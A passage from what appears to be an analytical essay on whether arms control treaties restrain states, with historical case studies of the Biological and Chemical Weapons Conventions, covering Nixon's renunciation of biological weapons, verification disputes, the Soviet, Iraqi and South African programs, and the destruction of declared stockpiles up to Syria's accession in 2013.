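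These cases show that the trade-off influenced which agreements states reached and what those agreements covered. They are weaker evidence that the agreements restrained anybody, because Coe and Vaynman assume that the state would arm without a deal. They set aside as uninteresting the case in which it would not arm anyway, where a treaty merely codifies restraint. Their model explains how a treaty could cause restraint, but showing that a government wanted the weapon requires other evidence.

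Under the model, several things could also make the trade-off less severe. Better satellites reduce the need for inspectors, and open societies have fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to. Negotiators can also keep inspectors away from the most sensitive places. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes Vaynman's later work on whether newer technologies, including AI, would help.

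### Why agreements follow political upheaval

The Soviet Union changed its position on inspection under a new leader, and Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that such timing is common. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of interstate wars. In her view, agreements become more likely when a change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest makes one country's politics more volatile, because its rivals become less sure how it will behave.

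A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If upheaval lowers that certainty to something like 50 percent, a deal may be worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the old suspicion was right. Vaynman calls this path "risking." Upheaval also creates doubt between governments that had trusted each other without a written agreement. They tend to hedge by putting their restraint in writing, with light reporting requirements.

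Both sides had doubts about each other before they signed the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying President Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. The following September, three months before the signing, Reagan's officials argued in front of him about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

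Hedging produces treaties that codify existing restraint when they are signed and have an effect only if a party later changes its mind. Risking is more likely to produce treaties that restrain from the start, since at least one side expected the other to arm. Risking also makes the timing test harder to apply, because a new leader may have caused both the treaty and the restraint. Vaynman would answer that governments sign before they know whether the new leader is better than the old one. But she assumes that adversaries can gain from arms control and does not try to prove it against the realists.

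### Making it expensive to go back

Ratification can begin lock-in, because it often requires a government to pass a law, and sometimes to destroy stocks and set up an agency to deal with inspectors. If a later government wants the weapon, restarting the program usually costs more than continuing it would have. For example, a government that values the weapon at 6 would keep an existing program that costs 2, but would not build a new one for 10.

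Gas in the Second World War may be an example. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald report a near consensus among historians on three reasons why the two sides did not use it against each other. Each side threatened to retaliate in kind. Governments found gas abhorrent, and public opinion and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use, strengthened that view. And their armies were not ready for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald attribute much of this lack of readiness to legal and moral opposition between the wars, which kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. On this account, the law mattered less when wartime leaders were deciding whether to use gas than it had ten or fifteen years earlier, when their armies were deciding what to train for.

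New agencies can have a similar effect through the people they employ. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, cite the cleanup of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create agencies for the work and staff them with other ecologists. But existing agencies can resist. After the First World War, the American and British chemical warfare departments campaigned to survive and exaggerated how dangerous gas was. A treaty that bans the use of a weapon but leaves such departments in place does little to lock in restraint. According to Price and Tannenwald, delegates at the Washington conference of 1921–22 accepted a ban on gas partly because it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare.

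A state can also become locked into restraint without joining a treaty. The United States has never joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* describes how successive administrations responded to critics by gradually conceding that the mines were a humanitarian problem. They then looked for alternatives to mines, and gradual changes in doctrine, tactics and procurement narrowed their later choices. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the ban without joining the treaty. But this was an executive policy, which another president could reverse more easily than a ratified treaty.

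A state that gives up a weapon without a treaty will also lose its laboratories and experts. Lock-in therefore counts as an effect of the treaty only where the treaty added to it, for example through a law passed for ratification or a deadline for destroying stocks. The most convincing evidence would be a case where such a law or deadline hindered a later government that wanted the weapon. Continued restraint under governments that don't want the weapon isn't evidence of this effect.

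Lock-in is weakest where rulers can ignore their own laws. Morrow found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty on the laws of war if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to the behavior of other states. This may be because courts and legislatures can hold a democratic government to its promises. But Morrow treats a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply, which is closer to codification. Lock-in is also limited because the knowledge needed to build weapons tends to outlast the equipment. Iraq's weapons programs were gone by the late 1990s, but it had kept the people who could rebuild them.

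### Reputation and other bargains

When a government breaks a promise, other governments may be less willing to trust its next one. Because a treaty's wording is public, they can spot a breach more easily, and they may respond by demanding stronger guarantees or withholding trade, aid or military support. Finnemore and Sikkink note that a state known as a "rogue" loses trust and credibility in its dealings with other states. They think its leaders may also suffer at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what foreigners say about it.

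Linkage is a more direct mechanism, in which one side offers something unrelated to the weapon in return for restraint. For example, American troops stayed in West Germany when it accepted the 1963 test ban. If linkage explains a state's restraint, that restraint should weaken if the reward disappears while the weapon's military value stays the same. Aid and trade provide a better test of this than military protection, because a state that loses an ally's protection also needs the weapon more.

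Even a clear result would show only that a bargain had worked, and a political agreement with the same reward might have worked as well. The treaty adds something only if breaking it has worse consequences for a state than breaking an informal promise. The long-lasting voluntary moratoria on nuclear testing give reason to doubt that the difference is always large.

Reputation does little to restrain a state when a breach stays secret, or when the state is already so isolated that it has little trust left to lose. A reputation for cheating may also be limited to one area. A government that breaks an arms limit can still pay its debts, and its creditors may not care about the breach. Partners who badly need a state's oil or its army may overlook its breaches.

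Linkage can even prevent an arms agreement. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack. In 1933 a British cabinet committee heard that permanent inspection would show France that Britain lacked the forces to honor this guarantee. Britain's wish to look reliable under Locarno thus gave it a reason to refuse an arms treaty with permanent inspection.

### Stigma and the written rule

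Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and say norms spread in three stages. First, campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments one at a time. Many norms never get past this stage, but if enough governments agree, others begin to follow without much pressure at home, because they want to belong or to be well thought of. Finally, people stop debating the norm and take it for granted.

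Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before about a third of states have accepted it. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. About sixty states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. They admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one will. It also matters which states agree. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines does little for the norm by accepting a ban, while Britain and France, which both made them, probably helped it a good deal.

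Putting a norm into law helps because the text defines what counts as a violation, which governments often dispute, and can set out how they should respond together. Finnemore and Sikkink think that the existing rules on chemical and biological weapons were essential to coordinating the sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. A treaty also separates members from holdouts, so a government outside it has to explain itself, as the United States did when it insisted on keeping landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, because governments would not need to justify conduct that no one condemned.

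The chemical weapons taboo began with a declaration signed at the Hague in 1899, in which governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such weapon existed yet, so the signatories gave up nothing. Price and Tannenwald say that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant, and it did not prevent the gas attacks of the First World War. But it allowed later negotiators to present their own bans as a return to an old rule. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed a ban through the Washington conference against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. The resulting treaty never came into effect, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the interwar governments would have agreed on any ban without the 1899 declaration.

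The 1899 declaration scores zero on the depth test. If Price and Tannenwald are right, it still had a large effect a generation later. But their argument depends on a long chain of events, and other things could have produced the same revulsion, above all the experience of the war.

Those who use gas have also become less willing to defend it openly. In the First World War, Germany argued that gas was no crueler than artillery. In the 1980s, Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then claimed to support the general rule against it. Both sides in Syria also denied using it, and Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, thought the denials had strengthened the taboo. A denial shows that the user expected harmful consequences from being seen to use gas, but not serious enough ones to prevent the attack. According to BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price credits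 the taboo more to history than to international law, because gas seemed less acceptable the longer armies went without using it.

With nuclear weapons, restraint came before any treaty specifically banned their use. Price and Tannenwald, writing in the 1990s, when there was still no such treaty, judged the nuclear taboo to be probably stronger than the chemical weapons taboo. A stigma can therefore develop without a treaty. A treaty could still spread the stigma faster or make it more precise, but restraint and a widely shared taboo do not by themselves prove that a treaty caused the restraint.

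States that stay outside a treaty can help test whether it adds to stigma. Adam Bower's 2017 book on treaties without the great powers compares the landmine ban with the International Criminal Court. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Bower found that several states outside the landmine treaty had partly adapted to it and accepted a complete ban as an eventual goal, while others promoted looser rules. The court had less influence on states that had not joined. It intrudes further on sovereignty and depends more on states' resources, which gives powerful governments more ways to obstruct it.

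Bower concluded in an earlier dissertation, *Norm development without the great powers*, that campaigners can do better with a strict treaty that some powers reject than with a weaker one that all accept. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he calls landmines a hard case for his theory. They are hard in that military powers opposed the ban, but a great power can do without landmines much more easily than without missiles.

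Stigma restrains a government least when it does not regard its enemy as an equal. The 1899 declaration bound its members only in wars among themselves, and Price and Tannenwald argue that joining such agreements was one of the marks of a "civilized" state. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, it claimed that the Ethiopians did not deserve that status. Stigma against one weapon can also lead armies to use others that do similar damage. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast.

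### Did the taboo come from uselessness?

Realists reply that states give up weapons that are not much use to them and then claim moral credit for it. Price and Tannenwald describe this view as treating norms as "frosting on the cake". In the realist account, gas depends on the wind and is a burden to transport. Nuclear weapons are too destructive for most purposes, and a rival may retaliate.

Price and Tannenwald first answer with cases where the weapon would have been useful and retaliation was unlikely. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. It also did not use nuclear weapons in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Indochina during its first ten years with the bomb, when it had a near monopoly. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary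 of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any others, and records of their discussions on Korea suggest that hostile public opinion worried them more than any material obstacle.

These cases are evidence against the idea that the weapons were useless. They don't show that stigma was decisive each time, and Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that shortages of bombs, doubts about their effect on the battlefield and chance also played a part.

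Price and Tannenwald's second answer is that the norm partly determines how useful a weapon is. An army that has never trained with gas will find it of little use, and it may not have trained because gas was already disreputable. This is plausible, but it makes their theory, like Gray's paradox, hard to refute. If unreadiness, public opinion and fear of retaliation all count as effects of the taboo, almost no evidence could count against the theory. Checking when an army lost interest in gas helps to some extent. The realists have the better explanation if this happened before there was any serious legal or public opposition, and Price and Tannenwald have the better one if it happened only afterwards.

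Most of their evidence also concerns use, whereas most arms control treaties limit what states may build and keep. The Geneva Protocol left states free to hold stocks of gas, and governments can find it shameful to use a weapon long before they find it shameful to own one. By the early 1990s, the argument over chemical weapons had moved to possession. Several Arab states objected to the new convention banning them outright because they would have to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones. They did not defend the use of gas.

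## The Biological Weapons Convention: renunciation before the treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban the possession of an entire class of weapon. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. Declassified papers from his review show what officials thought the weapons were worth and what they wanted from a treaty, so judging what the United States would have done without the convention takes less guesswork than usual.

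### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in the summer of 1968 and submitted a draft convention to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by officials from several American agencies, describes the draft, which would have banned making, possessing or using biological weapons, and any research aimed at producing them. It included no routine inspections, though the UN could investigate complaints. Many delegations disliked the draft because it left out chemical weapons. In September the Soviet Union offered a rival draft that covered both and relied on each state to police itself.

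The United States had begun its own review before Britain submitted its draft. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, traces the review to a 30 April 1969 memo from Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who asked for a study because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programs to grow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the study four weeks later. Nixon announced the outcome on 25 November. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, Kissinger told the agencies that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare and do only defensive research. He asked Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The United States would also support the "principles and objectives" of the British draft, but Kissinger left its specific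 provisions for later.

The announcement did not settle the fate of toxins, which are poisons produced by living things and could count as either chemical or biological weapons. The American stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only one toxin, an incapacitating agent, deserved more research. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, argued that keeping toxins as weapons would undermine the president's announcement, and that the harm to America's reputation would outweigh their military value. Nixon renounced them too, in an order that the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Toxins* dates to 20 February 1970. There was still no treaty, but Nixon's public promise had already made an exception for toxins embarrassing.

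The Defense Department then planned to destroy the stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. The U.S. Army's history dates the phase-down of the program to 1969–72. However, the CIA secretly kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, which came to light only during a Senate investigation in 1975. With nobody outside the agency checking, the CIA did not fully obey its own government's order to destroy weapons.

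In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately, and negotiators finished the convention that year. Nixon sent it to the Senate on 10 August 1972, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The Senate did not consent until December 1974, and the convention entered into force in March 1975. It gave its parties nine months to destroy any biological weapons they held, but the US Army had already finished destroying its own.

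### Why Washington gave the weapons up

American policy had once been much more permissive. Presidential guidance in force from 1959 to 1963 called for readiness to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make the armed forces more effective. By 1969 few officials thought that biological weapons would do so. In a summary that October, the National Security Council staff described biological agents as unreliable and hard to control. They were also slow, since to retaliate the United States would have to detect an attack, deliver its own agents and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

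The American program was already modest, with eight aircraft spray devices for biological agents and no missiles ready to carry them. Annual research spending had fallen from $39 million in 1964 to about $30 million, and the Defense Department had stopped replacing decayed stocks in August, pending the review. Kissinger remarked at a meeting on 30 October that this lack of interest was a form of tacit arms control, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969).

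Nuclear weapons also made biological weapons seem redundant. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine the United States using biological weapons first, almost as a strategic weapon, but he thought it would also be using nuclear weapons in those circumstances. Kissinger asked why it would then need the biological ones.

Weaker states had more use for biological weapons than the United States did. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group thought that a country with even limited modern industry could make crude ones cheaply, partly in existing pharmaceutical plants. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before it could acquire nuclear ones. The United States would therefore give up little under a general ban, which might deny other states a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. This fits Mearsheimer's view that great powers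 write rules to suit themselves.

The administration also had reason to act because of public controversy over accidents in testing and transporting chemical weapons and over American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records that a military procurement act restricting the transport and open-air testing of these agents became law on 19 November, six days before Nixon's announcement. Nixon also saw a political opportunity. The day after his announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this.

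The Joint Chiefs dissented and wanted to keep a full capability, including lethal agents. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said germs would be highly effective against civilians. He also warned that if a strict treaty limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Laird's office and the other agencies favored defensive research only, but another president might have sided with the Chiefs.

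The best evidence for codification is a short exchange at the October meeting. Richard Pedersen of the State Department said that if the United States limited itself unilaterally, it could then argue for the treaty by pointing to what the country would gain from it. Kissinger thought they should use this argument for the British draft "if we are moving in that direction anyhow". Spiers had just said that the draft was not a high priority. The officials were deciding whether the United States needed biological weapons, and they saw a treaty mainly as a way to get other states to give them up too.

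Britain had made its proposal before Nixon's decision and the officials had the draft in front of them, so the timing is less clear-cut than it first appears. The National Security Council staff noted that the United States could support the draft only if the country limited itself to defensive research. The American ambassador to the UN told Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the American position remained unsettled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official guide to the papers. International talks can put pressure on a government long before there is a treaty to sign. These talks probably affected when Nixon decided and may have made the decision easier. But the Joint Chiefs lost the argument mainly because nobody else saw much military use for the weapons.

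### Why the convention has no inspectors

The American decision also helps explain the convention's best-known weakness, its lack of a verification system. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspections the United States could not determine whether another country could produce biological weapons. Kissinger added that without intrusive inspections no one could tell whether a plant was doing biological warfare work, let alone whether that work was offensive or defensive.

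In most arms talks this would have been a reason to refuse the treaty, but William Cargo of the State Department pointed out that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group agreed in its November report that, if the United States kept only a research program, the British treaty would leave it no less secure than having no treaty at all. A state that gives up a weapon only if its rivals do the same needs to know whether they have, but the United States had set no such condition. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this kind of case.

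The convention's members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Legality therefore depends largely on purpose, so the same culture of anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Unlike the later ban on chemical weapons, the convention has no inspectors of its own. A party that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

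### What the treaty added

The convention made the American renunciation a legal obligation. Previously, a president could have reversed it with a memorandum. Officials expected the treaty to constrain future policy, not just record existing policy. One of the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's arguments against the British draft was that it would deprive the United States of options it might want later.

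A later president who wanted biological weapons would have to give three months' notice of withdrawal from the convention and explain what extraordinary events justified it. Congress would also have to repeal the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which makes it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Congress passed this law to implement the convention, so the treaty helped create this barrier. The loss of production plants was another barrier, since officials estimated in 1969 that resuming production from scratch would take two or three years. The treaty did not contribute to that loss, because Nixon had ordered an end to the weapons program before the treaty existed.

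No president is known to have tried to overcome these barriers, but the 1980s provide a partial test. In its 1984 compliance report, the American government accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological program, and it repeated the charge for years (Ford 2020, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*). If American restraint had depended on Soviet restraint, the United States should have started to rebuild its own program. It did not, and Congress passed the 1989 law while the accusation still stood. This is consistent with the United States having given up the weapon for its own reasons.

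The Reagan administration resumed production of chemical weapons in 1987, when no treaty yet prohibited possessing them. The same government, facing the same rival, did not resume production of biological weapons, which the Convention banned. This comparison cannot separate the treaty's effect from the difference in military value, because Nixon's review had found chemical weapons better suited to the battlefield, and he had kept them for retaliation when he renounced biological weapons.

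The convention may have done more to restrain weaker states, for which biological weapons were a cheap alternative to nuclear ones. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. But the delays and unpredictability that put off American planners may also have put off others. France refused to sign in 1972 because the convention had no means of verification, yet it passed its own law against biological weapons that year. It joined only in 1984, so it had renounced the weapons for twelve years without being bound by the treaty.

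Other holdouts are less informative. Israel has never signed, and Egypt has signed but not ratified. Neither claims to have biological weapons, which could reflect stigma, a lack of interest or secrecy. No party has withdrawn from the convention, so there is no evidence of how a state behaves once the obligation ends.

### Three programs the convention did not stop

The Soviet Union ratified the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons program known. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Defectors exposed the program, which the convention's procedures had not detected (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Russia later acknowledged that it had inherited an offensive program. In 2020 the United States still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed what was left of it or converted it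 to peaceful use. The convention did not restrain the Soviet government, and there was no existing Soviet restraint for it to codify.

Iraq is a weaker test of the treaty because it was not a full member while it was building its weapons. It signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991, and until then it had only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Before the 1991 Gulf War it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison made by mold. It ratified after its defeat, when the Security Council called on it to do so, but did not admit to an offensive program until 1995, under pressure from UN inspectors. The Security Council had given those inspectors powers after the war that the convention gives to nobody. Iraq's record shows that signature alone was not enough, but not whether full membership would have made a difference.

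South Africa was a full party to the convention from 1975 and began its secret chemical and biological program, Project Coast, in 1981. Its scientists cultured anthrax and other agents and supplied poisons for killing opponents of apartheid. As far as is known, they never produced biological weapons that an army could use in battle. The government closed the program in the early 1990s, and hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission exposed much of it in 1998. The convention may have discouraged a larger program, but the government may also have had little use for one, since small quantities are enough for assassinations, a purpose for which the CIA had also collected biological agents.

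### What secrecy shows

None of the three governments admitted to its program while it was running, and no government today openly claims to have biological weapons. A government that keeps such weapons secret can't threaten an enemy with them, can't easily train its army to use them, and loses credibility if others discover the program. A government that accepts these drawbacks presumably expects open possession to be worse.

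Fear of exposure did not stop the Soviet, Iraqi or South African programs, just as it had not stopped the gas attacks that governments denied. The treaty does not explain all of the secrecy. At the October 1969 meeting, more than two years before anyone signed the convention, the CIA's representative told Kissinger that the agency had no information on Soviet plans for biological weapons. Armies also hide many legal weapons. The treaty did make exposure more damaging, because it would now reveal a breach of international law. Soviet officials blamed the deaths in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat.

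The known cases are also a biased sample. If a government never started a program because the convention made it legally and politically risky, that decision would leave little trace. Defectors and inspectors find only the programs that went ahead, and they may not find all of those. The three violations therefore prove that the treaty can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it has worked.

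### The argument over verification since 2001

Governments began negotiating a protocol to strengthen the convention in the 1990s. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001 because it doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and worried about exposing American biodefense research and companies' confidential information. The transparency–security trade-off is acute here because harmless laboratories can hold the same germs and equipment as weapons plants.

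The talks remained deadlocked until 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In February 2026 delegates agreed on text to expand the convention's small support unit but left the number of staff blank (CBW Events, 2026). By the end of the August session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft.

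That figure makes the remaining disagreement look smaller than it is. The draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, not an inspectorate, and in August delegates were still negotiating over what the new group could discuss and whether any arrangements could be legally binding. They settled most of the list of topics on the last day. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally binding", and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. If the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the paragraphs it has already accepted. The current group's last session before its mandate expires is due to open on 7 December 2026 and last five days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process could implode.

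In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would develop an AI system to verify compliance. Such a system might compare trade records, equipment purchases, scientific papers and satellite images to identify laboratories that deserve a closer look. It might also expose fewer commercial secrets than sending inspectors to every site. But it would face the problem Kissinger raised in 1969, because a suspicious pattern of purchases does not show what a laboratory intends to do with its germs. Finding out would probably require an on-site inspection, and the convention's members have not agreed that any state must allow one.

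## The Chemical Weapons Convention: destroying stockpiles under inspection

Governments banned chemical weapons two decades after biological ones, mainly because armies still wanted them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas, and many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate with gas, so in practice they promised only not to use it first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, it and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tonnes of mustard and nerve agents.

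### What Washington and Moscow had already decided

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and as its stockpile aged, some of the rockets leaked. In November 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy the old weapons by September 1994. No treaty required this, which supports the codification argument, but Congress also intended to replace the obsolete stockpile with a modern one. The Army wanted binary weapons, which carry two less dangerous chemicals that mix in flight to make a nerve agent, and production began in December 1987.

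Mikhail Gorbachev announced in April 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons. In June 1990 he and President George H. W. Bush signed an accord to make no more of them and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The two governments never finished the inspection rules, and the accord never entered into force.

Negotiators in Geneva were meanwhile working on a complete ban. The United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stock until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined, and it wanted to remain free to retaliate with gas. Bush gave up both demands in May 1991. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The US Senate had consented to ratification five days earlier, and Russia ratified that November.

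The 1990 accord provides an unusually precise baseline for measuring the convention's depth. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The accord would have removed about 60,000 of the combined 70,000 tonnes. On this baseline, the convention added only the last 10,000, about a seventh of the total, though those were the tonnes both governments had meant to keep.

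But Russia in the 1990s could not carry out the accord. It opened its first destruction plant in December 2002, the month the accord's deadline expired. If the realistic alternative to the convention was a bankrupt government guarding 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in sheds, the convention may have had a much larger effect. However, the United States spent about $1 billion on one Russian destruction plant under an aid program it began in 1991, before the convention opened for signature. It would probably have paid for some destruction without the convention. It is less clear that Russia would have destroyed everything or let foreign inspectors watch.

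### What the convention added

Members of the convention may not develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also may not use tear gas as a method of warfare, though their police may use it against rioters. The ban depends on purpose, so members may use chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs. A new member must declare its stocks within 30 days. The original members had ten years from entry into force to destroy theirs, until April 2007, and could ask for up to five more.

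The convention also created an inspectorate, which the biological weapons treaty lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, watched the destruction of declared stocks and still inspects commercial chemical plants. Wasil and colleagues note that it can also investigate alleged violations and carry out challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, one member demands access to a suspicious site in another, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, a compromise between transparency and security.

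No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although several accused others of cheating. A search that found nothing would have embarrassed the government that requested it and helped the one it had accused. The power to request an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody has tested how well such inspections work against a government determined to hide something.

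Trade limits gave reluctant states another reason to join. Since 2000, the convention has forbidden members to trade with non-members in listed chemicals that have commercial uses but can also serve as weapons or ingredients for them. During the Senate debate in 1997, American chemical companies warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The warning helped win the Senate's approval, though 26 senators voted against the treaty.

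Eight states have declared stocks:

| State | Joined | Declared | Finished destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 1994 | about 16 tonnes | 2007 |
| South Korea | 1997 | not published | 2008 |
| India | 1996 | about 1,000 tonnes | 2009 |
| Russia | 1997 | about 40,000 tonnes | 2017 |
| Libya | 2004 | about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, plus ingredients | 2018 |
| Iraq | 2009 | remnants in two bunkers | 2018 |
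| United States | 1997 | nearly 30,000 tonnes | 2023 |
| Syria | 2013 | about 1,300 tonnes, and more in 2026 | first declaration by 2016; later finds under way |

The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) confirmed the same day that all declared stockpiles were gone, and reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. More than nine-tenths of that came from the United States and Russia, which had already decided to make large cuts, so the tonnage is a poor guide to how much the convention changed.

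Both superpowers missed the final deadline of April 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The U.S. Army first estimated that its program would cost $1.7 billion, but it cost about $40 billion. People living near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky objected to burning chemical agents nearby, and Congress made the Army find other methods. Much of the delay therefore had nothing to do with wanting to keep the weapons.

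The other members imposed no penalty. In 2011 they voted, over Iran's objection, to require regular progress reports and new target dates. This is how the Chayeses think states should treat a party that is late but trying. Downs and colleagues could answer that the United States needed no threat of punishment because its own law already required destruction. But Congress had postponed that law's 1994 deadline several times before the convention entered into force. A government that has merely lost interest in a weapon can leave it in a guarded bunker, which costs little in any given year. Having to explain each delay in The Hague probably helped keep destruction funded, although leaking rockets and anxious neighbors also put pressure on Congress.

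### The stocks that came out of hiding

India provides better evidence of a treaty effect. In August 1992 it signed a joint declaration with Pakistan in which both promised never to develop, acquire or use chemical weapons, but the declaration had no inspectors. In June 1997, within weeks of the convention's entry into force, India admitted having about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent. It finished destroying this stockpile in March 2009.

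India had thus made two promises about the same weapon, and it disclosed its stockpile only under the one that required declarations and inspections. It may have wanted the gas less by then, since it was about to test nuclear weapons, but a government that had only lost interest could have disposed of the stock quietly. India instead made an embarrassing admission, with Pakistan watching, and paid to destroy the stock in front of foreign inspectors.

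South Korea destroyed its stockpile even though North Korea has never joined the convention and, by Seoul's estimate, has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. This shows that a state can give up weapons without the same restraint from its rival. South Korea may have lost little by doing so, because it has an American alliance and a strong conventional army. It was still so reluctant to be identified that OPCW documents referred to it only as "a State Party".

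Albania and Libya are weaker evidence. Albania had already joined when officials found mustard agent from the communist period in bunkers outside Tirana. They reported it in 2003, and the United States paid for its destruction. The convention gave the Albanians a procedure to follow but did not make them give up anything they wanted.

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya gave up chemical weapons it had gone to great trouble to acquire, but it announced the decision in December 2003, after months of secret talks with Washington and London, and joined the convention only afterwards. Libya wanted an end to its isolation, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. The convention codified the chemical part of that bargain. Gaddafi held some weapons back. After he fell in 2011, his successors declared mustard-filled shells that inspectors had not found in seven years of work there.

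### Syria: joining under threat

Syria accepted the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but stayed outside the convention for its first sixteen years, and regarded chemical weapons as a counter to Israel's nuclear weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The United States prepared airstrikes. To avoid them, and under pressure from Washington and Moscow, President Bashar al-Assad agreed to join the convention and hand over his stocks, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syria acceded on 14 September, less than four weeks after the attack.

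The timing shows that the threat of force made Assad join the convention. It had been open to Syria since 1993, and its trade limits and stigma had not persuaded him to join, but he did so within a month of the threat.

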